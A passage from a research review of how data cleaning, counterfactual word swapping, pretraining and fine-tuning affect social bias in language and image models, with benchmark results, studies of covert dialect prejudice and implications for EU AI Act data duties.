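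The last step swaps words from the overrepresented group for words from the others. Developers often add the swapped sentence to the data and keep the original, but this pipeline replaces the original so that the dataset doesn't grow. The researchers compared two methods:

- Basic swapping changes each eligible sentence with a probability of one half.
- Context-aware swapping changes only as many sentences as it needs to even out the counts. It skips sentences about politics or history, so that a past president doesn't change sex. A language model usually picks the new word, and then checks the result for errors of grammar and fact.

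### Cleaner data, at a price for age and religion

The researchers cleaned Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from news sites, Wikipedia and other web pages. One person then checked 100 sentences for each method. An unchanged sentence counted as correct if a swap would have spoiled it.

| | Original score | Score after basic swapping | Score after context-aware swapping | Correct decisions, basic | Correct decisions, context-aware |
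|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

For gender, context-aware swapping gave a lower score and better sentences. Writers often use "he" and "she" in passing, so many sentences still make sense after a swap, but they rarely mention age or religion unless it matters to the sentence. Basic swapping turned a Lutheran credit union into a "satsangi" one, after a Hindu term, and changed a complaint that a baseball statistics system was spoiling our children into one about "our midlevels". Context-aware swapping avoided most such changes by altering only 2% of the sentences about age and 6% of those about religion, so the scores hardly changed. A rule that rewarded low scores would therefore favour basic swapping, even though it made the right decision about religion only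 6% of the time.

The gender score also doesn't show that basic swapping reversed the imbalance. Small Heap had about 592,000 male words and 235,000 female ones. Basic swapping changed about 190,000 sentences, and each change turned at least one male word into a female one. That left at most about 402,000 male words, which is less than half the total. The score of 0.121 therefore implies that about 62% of the gendered words were now female.

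### Why uncleaned text is the right comparison

Görge and colleagues used the text they had cleaned for gender to fine-tune three pretrained models: Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. They compared the results with the original models and with copies fine-tuned on a similar amount of uncleaned text about men and women from the same collection. The second comparison was meant to separate the effect of cleaning from that of further training.

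The models took four established bias tests and one test of general ability:

- RedditBias checks whether a model predicts Reddit sentences about women less well than the same sentences about men. It reports a t-value, which is negative for bias against women and 0 for no difference.
- BBQ asks questions about short scenes that leave out the answer. It measures how far the model leans towards stereotyped answers when it should say that it can't tell, with 0 for no lean.
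- CrowS-Pairs gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped version more probable. The ideal is 50%.
- HONEST measures how often a model completes sentences about a group with hurtful words, so lower is better.
- HellaSwag tests common sense by asking the model to choose the likeliest continuation of a scene.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The gender-neutral text is another team's version of Small Heap that uses "they" and neutral job titles.

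| Fine-tuning text | RedditBias | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | HONEST | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | −4.75 | 0.112 | 64.1% | 0.147 | 60.0% |
| Uncleaned | −1.16 | 0.016 | 60.3% | 0.124 | 53.6% |
| Gender-neutral | −1.47 | 0.155 | 64.1% | 0.146 | 54.9% |
| Cleaned, basic swapping | −1.41 | 0.056 | 63.1% | 0.117 | 54.0% |
| Cleaned, context-aware swapping | −1.55 | 0.077 | 62.5% | 0.121 | 54.6% |

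Both models trained on cleaned text were less biased than the untouched model on all four bias tests. But the model trained on uncleaned text was even less biased on RedditBias, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, and only slightly more biased than the cleaned-text models on HONEST.

The choice of baseline changes the conclusion for the smaller Llama model too. Two Llama models, two swapping methods and four bias tests give 16 comparisons. Models trained on cleaned text did better than the untouched models in all 16, but better than models trained on uncleaned text in only six. A study that compared them only with the untouched models would have reported consistent success. Qwen trained on cleaned text did poorly against both baselines, doing better than the untouched model in one of eight comparisons and better than the model trained on uncleaned text in two of eight.

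The gaps between the fine-tuned models are mostly too small to show that cleaning did harm. By the usual convention, a t-value between about −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance, so the RedditBias results show no clear bias in any fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a set of 320 pairs, in which case the gap between uncleaned text and context-aware swapping would be seven pairs.

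The researchers report only one training run for each version, although overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.9 percentage points across the ten random seeds that Yahia and colleagues compared. The BBQ results may also contain an error, because the untouched versions of both Llama models have the same published score, 0.1123. Such an error would not affect the comparison between cleaned and uncleaned text.

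### Male and female jobs

Görge and colleagues also designed a narrower test, closer to what the pipeline had changed. The models completed each of 20 sentence openings, such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times. Ten of the jobs are stereotypically female and ten are stereotypically male. The table shows women's share of the gendered words, calculated from the published scores, with the female jobs first in each pair.

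| Fine-tuning text | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 71% / 21% | 73% / 25% | 78% / 36% |
| Uncleaned | 60% / 20% | 72% / 19% | 85% / 29% |
| Cleaned, basic swapping | 85% / 64% | 88% / 59% | 98% / 85% |
| Cleaned, context-aware swapping | 74% / 47% | 87% / 51% | 95% / 65% |

On this test, only training on cleaned text had a large effect. After context-aware swapping, both Llama models wrote about women and men almost equally often in stereotypically male jobs. But they still made most nurses, secretaries and librarians female, and did so more often than after training on uncleaned text.

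The researchers blame the direction of the swaps. Because men were overrepresented, the pipeline only replaced male words with female ones, so the training text gained female engineers but no male nurses. Basic swapping overshot in the models, as it had in the data.

The pipeline weakened the link between gender and occupation in two Llama models, rather than just making every job more female. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between female and male jobs was 40 percentage points after training on uncleaned text, 27 after context-aware swapping and 21 after basic swapping. In Llama 3.2 1B, it fell from 53 points to 36 with context-aware swapping. Swapping in both directions might have weakened the link further, for instance by making some female nurses male, but a score that counts only total male and female words gives a developer no reason to do so.

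Twenty short openings are a narrow basis for conclusions about ordinary use, because Lum and colleagues found little agreement between results even across longer writing tasks.

### Doubts about the benchmarks

The established tests may have missed real improvements because many of their questions are poor. Crowdworkers wrote the sentences for both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar benchmark. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) summarises a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues, which found that many CrowS-Pairs examples do not clearly define the stereotype they are supposed to test. However, *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that crowdworkers judged 80% of a sample of its examples valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet.

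*BanStereoSet* (2024) describes faults corrected while adapting StereoSet to Bangla. In 58 sentences, the groups or attributes were unrelated, so preferring one over the other was weak evidence of bias. Another 47 relied on harmless or irrelevant stereotypes. Görge and colleagues found similar problems when they used StereoSet to test their stereotype filter. They kept 237 of 336 sentences after two annotators removed those that both considered flawed. To test the models, they used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs that corrects many of the original's faults.

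CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet look alike, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports that they capture stereotypes differently, so even with good sentence pairs, a correction could improve one score and not the other. Neither benchmark has right answers in the ordinary sense. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) points out that BBQ does, so researchers can use it to measure accuracy alongside bias and check whether a model answers that it doesn't know.

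BBQ scores are hard to interpret without that accuracy figure. A model that guesses at random also scores close to 0, because its wrong answers follow the stereotype about as often as they contradict it. Weak models may not give a valid answer at all. Yahia and colleagues found that this happened often with models from early in pretraining, even after five worked examples. Görge and colleagues used a version of BBQ in which the model writes its answer freely and software matches it to the options, and they published the bias score without the accuracy.

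Llama 3.1 8B may therefore have seemed fairer after fine-tuning partly because it had become less capable. Its HellaSwag accuracy fell by five to six points with every kind of text. Ability and measured bias tend to rise together, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found a correlation of 0.75 between them across 16 standard language models. The loss of ability could help explain why fine-tuning on uncleaned text, which still contained stereotypes, improved the bias scores. It affects the comparison between cleaned and uncleaned text less, because those models lost similar amounts of ability.

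### Too little text, or the wrong stage of training

The researchers attribute the mixed results mainly to the small size of the dataset. They fine-tuned on 18.7 million tokens, while the Llama 3 models had already learned from about 15 trillion, some 800,000 times as many. Deleting stereotypes from such a small dataset doesn't contradict the ones a model has already learned. Contradicting them may take many examples of the opposite.

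The training method may also have limited the effect. Low-rank adaptation freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The researchers chose it because it takes little compute and tends to preserve what a model has already learned, but that preservation is a disadvantage when the aim is to remove some of what it learned. The training did change the models, though. Training on uncleaned text moved Llama 3.1 8B's RedditBias score from −4.75 to −1.16, and training on cleaned text raised women's share in the male jobs by at least 26 points. The amount of data and the training method can explain why old associations survived, but not why the benchmarks showed so little difference between cleaned and uncleaned text.

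The evidence is more favourable for changing the text used in pretraining, which Görge and colleagues did not try. For *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, researchers returned four of the models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to a point shortly before the end of pretraining. They then repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the total, with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one. The original models had seen the same text in the same order without the swaps, so they were the proper baseline. All four altered models chose stereotyped pronouns for occupations less often, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, but they fluctuated so much during training that the researchers questioned the test's reliability.

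That result suggests that the amount of changed text matters more than how early the model sees it. Yahia and colleagues found that the bias scores of a small OLMo 2 model rose most steeply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, which might suggest that later corrections come too late. The swaps in Pythia came at the very end and still worked, but they covered more than a thousand times as much text as Görge and colleagues used. They were also much too crude for a product, since they removed "he" from the text altogether. They show that changing the data can greatly change a model's bias, but not that balanced data would produce a balanced model.

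*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tested a more realistic correction on a small model that learns to fill in missing words. Before training it from scratch, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the text 59% longer. They trained a control model on the same text with an equal number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Stereotype scores fell clearly in the model trained on swapped sentences and only slightly in the control, and the result held across four random seeds. The swapped text slowed learning at first, but the model nearly caught up. In another version, a language model rewrote the training text with references to race and gender randomly swapped, which lowered stereotype scores further and slightly improved the trained model's ability.

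The BabyLM result is good evidence that swapping works better from the start of training, because the control rules out the effect of having more text. It is weaker evidence about chat models, because the model was tiny by current standards and the scores came from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which are both flawed.

A firm that licenses Llama and fine-tunes it on its own records is in much the same position as Görge and colleagues. It could clean those records carefully, as Article 10 may require, and still get a model that scores no better than one trained on the uncleaned records.

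## Whether a cleaner pretrained model stays cleaner after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning supplies only a tiny part of the text a model learns from. One argument for cleaning the pretraining data instead is that the first developer could do it once and every product built on the model would benefit. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption behind this argument, which they named the bias transfer hypothesis. It holds that the stereotypes a model learns in pretraining pass into the models that others fine-tune from it and cause harm there. A weaker version holds only that the pretrained model is the main cause of that harm.

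### Biographies and comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, for two tasks. In one, it read online biographies with the pronouns removed and chose the person's occupation from a list of 28. For each occupation, the researchers divided the model's success rate on biographies that had used "she" by its rate on those that had used "he". In the other task, the model labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", the researchers measured how often the model labelled harmless comments that mentioned the term as toxic.

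They also measured bias in the pretrained model. For the occupations, they compared the probabilities it gave to "she" and "he" in sentences like "she is a surgeon". For the identity terms, they scored how negative its completions were for sentences about each group.

They then altered the model before fine-tuning. They either added random noise to the numbers that represent words, or used an algorithm that estimates which part of those numbers encodes gender and subtracts it. In the most extreme test, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights, so the model had no bias from pretraining.

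None of these changes made much difference in the biography task. The model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of disparities across occupations as the ordinary one, with a correlation of 0.93, and the correlation was 0.96 after the strongest use of the debiasing algorithm. The gaps also stayed similar in size. The debiased model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". In the toxicity task, skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the typical disparity but did not shrink the largest ones, such as the one for "gay".

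The researchers also fitted a regression to the ordinary pretrained model's results. For occupation y, it was

log(ratio for y) = β₀ + β₁ × (pretrained bias for y) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies for y)

with adjustments for the wording of the test sentences. For toxicity, the last term was the share of comments mentioning a group that people had labelled toxic. The table shows R² with and without that term.

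| Task | Pretrained bias only | Pretrained bias and fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from biography | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| Toxic comments | 0.073 | 0.292 |

The fine-tuning data therefore explained far more of the variation than the pretrained model did. But the toxicity results give the hypothesis some support. Groups that the pretrained model described more negatively had more of their harmless comments flagged. The fine-tuning data did not account for this link, since adding it to the regression only lowered the coefficient for pretrained bias from 0.569 to 0.568.

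### Balancing and deleting words

Steed and colleagues evened out the share of "she" biographies in each occupation by discarding biographies of the more common gender. The disparities barely changed, even though that share had explained much of them. The researchers think the share is a proxy for how people write about men and women, which resampling doesn't alter.

In the toxicity task, the researchers deleted every fine-tuning comment that contained an identity term. After fine-tuning, the pretrained model still flagged mentions of much the same groups, and even labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. This pattern disappeared when they repeated the experiment without pretraining. A model apparently relies on its pretraining when the fine-tuning data contain nothing about a group. A company that deletes all mentions of a group to be safe may therefore increase the influence of the pretraining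 data.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) of the bank Wells Fargo repeated both tasks with BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. Changing the pretrained model again had little effect, and so did balancing the pronouns. They then looked for proxies by finding words that BERT represented as similar to "he" or "she". Deleting the top 75 of these words from the biographies reduced the pretrained model's bias in every occupation. This fits the evidence from ordinary records, where removing strong proxies also helped.

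### Small changes that worked for images

Results for image models were more hopeful. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one network to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and three others to detect hats, fringes and chubby faces, one each. They fine-tuned each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured bias by comparing its false positive rates for women and men. Starting from the gender network rather than the others made the result more biased for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) but not for the other seven.

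A pretrained network was more likely to pass on its bias when the attribute was hard to see or closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning data. The choice of pretrained network stopped affecting bias once there were around 512 fine-tuning pictures for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags.

The researchers then tested whether better fine-tuning data could correct the problem. They started with a dataset in which women were 20% of the people with eye bags, then raised that share without changing the number of pictures. The table shows the results for MoCo, a widely used pretrained network.

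| Women among people with eye bags | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A shift of 10 percentage points cut the gap by two-fifths without reducing accuracy, and a shift of 20 points nearly closed it. Reweighting the existing pictures instead of collecting new ones helped less, leaving a gap of −0.17 at 40%.

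Underrepresentation was also fairly easy to correct. In 12 tests, the researchers used a network pretrained without one of two kinds of example, such as brown hair in a task about light hair. They raised that kind's share of the positive fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30%. With 128 pictures, this was enough to match a network pretrained on the missing kind in six tests, and with 1,024 pictures, in eight.

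They also tested household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of them when 10% of its 128 fine-tuning pictures came from Dollar Street, and 21.7% when 20% did. A network with more geographically varied pretraining recognised 13.1% when 10% of its fine-tuning pictures came from Dollar Street. Using about 13 more Dollar Street pictures in fine-tuning therefore improved recognition more than changing the pretraining dataset did.

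These corrections are awkward to justify under the AI Act. In the eye-bag experiment, the test pictures kept the original 20% share, so the fairer model was fine-tuned on data that was a poorer match for its setting of use. A provider that deliberately departed from the actual proportions would have to argue that its data still had the "appropriate" statistical properties that Article 10 requires.

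Both studies found that fine-tuning data can outweigh pretraining, but their results differ on whether changing the proportions is enough. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. A biography contains many clues to gender besides pronouns, and balancing the number of men and women leaves those clues in place. The photographs were simpler, and the researchers themselves set the link between gender and a single attribute. They also retrained every layer of the network. Salman and colleagues had found that bias could survive fine-tuning on unbiased data, and the photograph researchers suggest that this was because some layers had been frozen. Bias may survive low-rank adaptation of language models for the same reason.

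### Wikipedia, web text and model size

Steed and colleagues changed a model that had already been pretrained, whereas a dataset duty would change the data a model is trained on. Ali, Panda and colleagues came closer to testing such a duty in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024). They pretrained BERT models in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, general web text or both. They measured each model's bias, then fine-tuned the model to detect toxic sentences and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless sentences about each of 50 groups.

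The choice of text clearly affected the pretrained models. Those trained on web text completed sentences about the groups most negatively, and the web text was more negative than Wikipedia about nearly every group. But gender stereotypes about occupations grew slightly with model size in models trained on Wikipedia, and seemed to shrink with size in those trained on web text.

After fine-tuning, the differences between the corpora mattered much less. Larger models made fewer false accusations and treated the groups more alike, whichever corpus they had learned from. Before fine-tuning, larger models had written more negative completions, which would have suggested the opposite result.

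"Gay", "queer" and "homosexual" remained outliers across all model sizes and pretraining corpora. Ali and colleagues think these words probably appeared more often in toxic sentences in the fine-tuning data. That explanation is uncertain because researchers made the fine-tuning sentences by inserting identity terms into templates. If every term went into the same templates, each would have appeared equally often in toxic sentences, and the difference would have to come from pretraining. The models were also small and briefly trained, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

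### Bias inside a model and bias in its use

Researchers call bias measured in the model itself intrinsic and bias measured in a task extrinsic. A rule for first developers would have to rely largely on intrinsic measures, because these developers do not know every task others will use the model for.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested WEAT, the most common intrinsic measure of bias, across hundreds of models. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. WEAT checks, for instance, whether male words are closer than female words to words about careers. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased by resampling the training text or adjusting the words' numbers afterwards. They then built systems that used the embeddings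 to detect hate speech in English or Spanish, or to work out whom a pronoun refers to in English.

WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with the systems' disparities across tasks and languages. The clearest positive relationship was in the pronoun task, and only for one of the two kinds of embedding. In English hate-speech detection, when the researchers changed the bias by resampling the text, lower WEAT scores tended to go with larger gaps in recall. A developer who balanced the text to lower the WEAT score could therefore have made that system less fair.

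One reason is that the measure and the task may concern different things. WEAT and the pronoun test both use words for careers, which have little to do with hate speech towards women. The kind of embedding that showed no relationship in the pronoun task also builds words from fragments, so changing one word's numbers affects other words unpredictably.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) later re-analyzed the original result by recalculating WEAT with words from the task tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. A mismatch between measures therefore explains part of the original result, and the task explains much of the rest. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1.

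The choice of test sentences can also affect the result. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated a comparison that had found a strong correlation, but took the intrinsic measure on a different dataset from the task, and the r² was only 0.025. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models on the biographies and found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias in the task, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, correlated less strongly. Five models are too few to rank the measures, but a developer who used CrowS-Pairs to show that cleaning had worked would have little basis for promising fairer decisions.

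### Corrections that survived fine-tuning

Some corrections to a pretrained model do last through later fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an added penalty for bias. It then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned the model again, without the penalty, for another task. The reduction in bias carried over in experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns.

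The best recent evidence comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They altered Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 using questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If p(x) is the probability the model gives to answer x, the training penalised

(p(stereotyped answer) − p(opposite answer))²

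It also penalised changes to the model's answers to neutral prompts. The researchers then used the models to classify people by credit risk, employment or income. They chose the version of each classifier on accuracy alone, then measured demographic parity and equalized odds. Fairness improved in most settings, with no significant loss of accuracy. Adding counterfactual data augmentation at the task stage improved fairness further.

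This conflicts with what Steed and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams corrected their models differently. Steed and colleagues used an algorithm that subtracted a gender direction from the representations of words, and fine-tuning could rebuild the link to gender from other clues. Arzaghi and colleagues trained the model itself to give balanced answers to questions about money and work, which were similar to the later decisions. Their models were also newer and far larger. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. The newer result shows that a fairer pretrained model can lead to fairer decisions. It does not show that a data rule would produce such a model, because neither team cleaned any pretraining text.

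### Bias that grows during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also strengthen a bias. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tuned BERT and three related models to guess the hidden word for the person in sentences about social groups. They report that ordinary training, which minimises the average error, often amplifies stereotypes.

Adding training sentences about more groups left BERT more biased about the groups already covered. After ordinary training on sentences about gender, race and religion, BERT chose the stereotyped option in 59.2% of StereoSet's examples. When the researchers added a larger number of sentences about age, disability and body type, which StereoSet doesn't test, the figure rose to 63.9%.

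The researchers' own method, a variant of group DRO that sorts sentences into groups automatically, lowered the two figures to 52.3% and 56.5%. They trained each version only once, and they measured what happens inside the model but not the decisions it makes.

Training on text written by other models carries a related risk. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained models on synthetic text based on the same collection of biographies. They found that bias can increase before strong signs of model collapse appear, meaning the loss of quality that comes from training on generated text. A company that adds generated records to its own and checks only their quality could miss the increase in bias.

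The effect of fine-tuning on bias can also depend on whether the model compares dialects directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning reduced average bias between dialects when the model did not have to compare them directly. When the model had to compare them, bias fell for some traits, such as determination, but rose for others, including intelligence and laziness. A recruitment model could therefore pass a bias test when it scores applicants one at a time but fail when it ranks them against each other.

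### Prompting instead of retraining

Many companies now adapt a large model only by writing instructions, which leaves its weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's bias carries over when it is adapted this way. They gave the model sentences that each mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and it had to choose which worker the pronoun referred to. In half of the sentences, either answer was possible. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers took the rate at which the model chose it when the pronoun was male and subtracted the rate when the pronoun was female.

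They used the same measure in two ways. For the intrinsic version, they compared the probabilities of the two occupations as continuations of a text. For the prompted version, they asked the model a multiple-choice question. Across occupations, the two versions' results correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. In a separate test covering other characteristics, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

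The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, is just as important. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Model | Intrinsic | Question without examples | Question with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

In the largest model, asking a question more than halved the bias but hardly changed which occupations leaned male or female. A company's instructions can therefore reduce bias even when the correlation is high. When the prompt stated the opposite of common stereotypes, such as that most flutists are men, Llama 3 8B's average bias fell to 9.3 points and its correlation with the intrinsic results became negative. But no prompt worked reliably across models and groups.

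Sivakumar and colleagues attribute the weaker links in earlier studies partly to those studies' use of different measures before and after adaptation. The method of adaptation matters at least as much. Their experiment used prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, so it comes close to asking one model the same question in two forms. They make no claim about causes.

### The first developer or the fine-tuner

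When a company trains a classifier on its own records, the evidence favours giving that company the main duty. The recruitment firm can examine its past applications and knows which decisions its tool will inform. Wang and Russakovsky make a similar argument, because harms depend on the context of use and a small dataset takes much less work to correct than a huge one. They propose that the makers of pretrained models document their data and any known biases. But a rule that only required the firm to balance headcounts would have achieved almost nothing in the biography task.

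If the firm only writes instructions for a licensed model, a rule about datasets can reduce bias only if it covers the original developer's data, and Article 10 may not. The firm can still choose among models, change its instructions and test the results.

Many companies fall between these cases, with a few hundred records about some groups or none at all. The experiments with small image sets and deleted identity terms suggest that pretraining matters most for these companies. Arzaghi and colleagues argue for shared responsibility, and they got their best results by correcting both the model and the task data. Under a shared duty, the first developer would have to give the fine-tuner more than a stereotype score, since such scores predict task disparities poorly. Technical access under Article 25(4) would be more useful if it let the fine-tuner test the model on the fine-tuner's own task.

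## What fine-tuning hides and brings back in chat models

A classifier that a company trains on its own records mostly follows those records. A chat model's developer, however, has already instruction-tuned it, partly to prevent prejudiced answers. This tuning changes what models write, as OLMo's tuned versions showed. But it can leave prejudices that ordinary questions don't reveal, and a company's later fine-tuning can undo some of the effects of the developer's tuning.

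### The same tweet in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether models judge people by how they write. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompts presented each tweet as something a person had said and never mentioned race. For a word x, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave it after the two versions:

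score(x) = average of log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English)]

A positive score means the model links the word more with speakers of African American English. The study also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since real applicants don't write the same things. The results were similar overall.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took the adjectives for their tests from a series of surveys, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits that best described ethnic groups. The traits that the models linked most strongly with African American English were more negative than those people chose for African Americans in any of the surveys. When the researchers named the racial group instead, four of the five models gave more positive traits than people had in any survey. The researchers call prejudice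 in response to the dialect covert and prejudice in response to the group's name overt.

The dialect also affected the models' judgements about jobs and crimes. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In two imaginary trials, the defendant's tweet was the only evidence:

| Judgement | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
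| Death rather than life in prison for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

No court decides cases this way, so the percentages don't predict the effect of a real system. But they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback (people's ratings of a model's answers), with GPT-3.5, which it had trained with that feedback. They rated the models' strongest stereotypes from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for overt stereotypes, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for covert ones. Larger models also showed less overt but more covert prejudice than smaller ones.

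Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Developers filter out open racism and train models not to repeat it, but common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. The feedback may even teach models to treat them unequally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often scored African American English lower than other text.

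### Preference training before and after

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are commercial models that may differ in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Aligning to What?* by doing the training themselves. They applied three kinds of preference training to Llama 3 8B and one of them to Mistral 7B, using public ratings of which answers were more helpful and less harmful. The models' covert associations kept the same overall pattern, while their overt ones generally changed more. Llama's associations were harder to change when it was trained on example answers before the preference training.

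The researchers also tried correcting the preference data by having GPT-3.5 translate it into African American English. They trained one model on the translation and another on an even mix of the original and translated data. Some scores shifted, but the general pattern remained. This is evidence against relying on representation alone, although the dialect was a machine imitation and the preference ratings were not about dialect.

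Llama 3 also associated African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. Averaging over all the traits could hide this pattern.

### Dialect in newer models

Covert prejudice has persisted in much newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts in both dialects. On average, the models called the African American English versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often. They also judged the writers of those versions hireable 31 points less often, and every model showed a gap in that direction.

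These gaps may be larger than they would be for real writing. Törnberg made the texts by systematically applying a list of dialect features, and Hofmann and colleagues found that the stereotypes get stronger when such features are denser. The hiring result also comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions.

The way a company uses a model also affects the model's bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested three chat models on 12 traits. When DeepSeek-V3 rated matching tweets together instead of separately, the gap between dialects grew by about half on average. Naming the dialects often widened the models' gaps further. This may not contradict the finding that overt prejudice has faded, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about a racial group, whereas this study labeled a tweet that the model could also read. A model may have learned to speak well of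 Black people without learning to ignore their dialect.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found smaller effects in housing. They measured how strongly ten open-weight models linked 260 sentences with words that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative words, while standard Nigerian English lowered it. The models linked speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, as possible neighbours, most strongly with the word "foreign". The contrast between the two Nigerian varieties suggests that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race.

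The average effects were small, only modestly larger than those from a trivial change such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. Abdullah and Orji measured word probabilities, not decisions, so their study is weaker evidence of harm to applicants than Törnberg's.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and biased answers

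A company can weaken a chat model's safeguards without adding any prejudiced text. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested this with chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2.5, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on about 20,800 examples at a time from two popular collections of ordinary conversations. After discarding failed runs and models that could no longer hold a conversation, they had 235 versions.

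To measure safety, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and counted the safe responses. To measure fairness, they used a shorter version of BBQ. Half of its scenes give the answer, and the other half leave it out, so the correct response to those is "can't tell."

Safety fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Fairness worsened more consistently. Accuracy fell significantly when the scene left out the answer, and a quarter of the fine-tuned models lost at least 13 points. The drop was largest on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. Even when the scene gave the answer, the models became less accurate and more biased.

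The lower accuracy on incomplete scenes shows that the models became less cautious, but not necessarily more prejudiced, because a wrong answer may follow a stereotype or contradict it. The bias scores on the complete scenes are better evidence of increased prejudice.

The training method affected fairness more than the choice of conversations did. Training only an added prompt and leaving the model unchanged reduced fairness the most. IA³, which learns to scale some of the model's internal signals, caused no significant loss of fairness. Low-rank adaptation fell in between.

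Taraghi and colleagues also fine-tuned 96 versions on programming exercises. Safety fell significantly, as did accuracy on the incomplete scenes, and bias on the complete scenes rose. An auditor looking for gender or ethnic bias would find little to correct in those exercises.

### From animal breeding to equality at work

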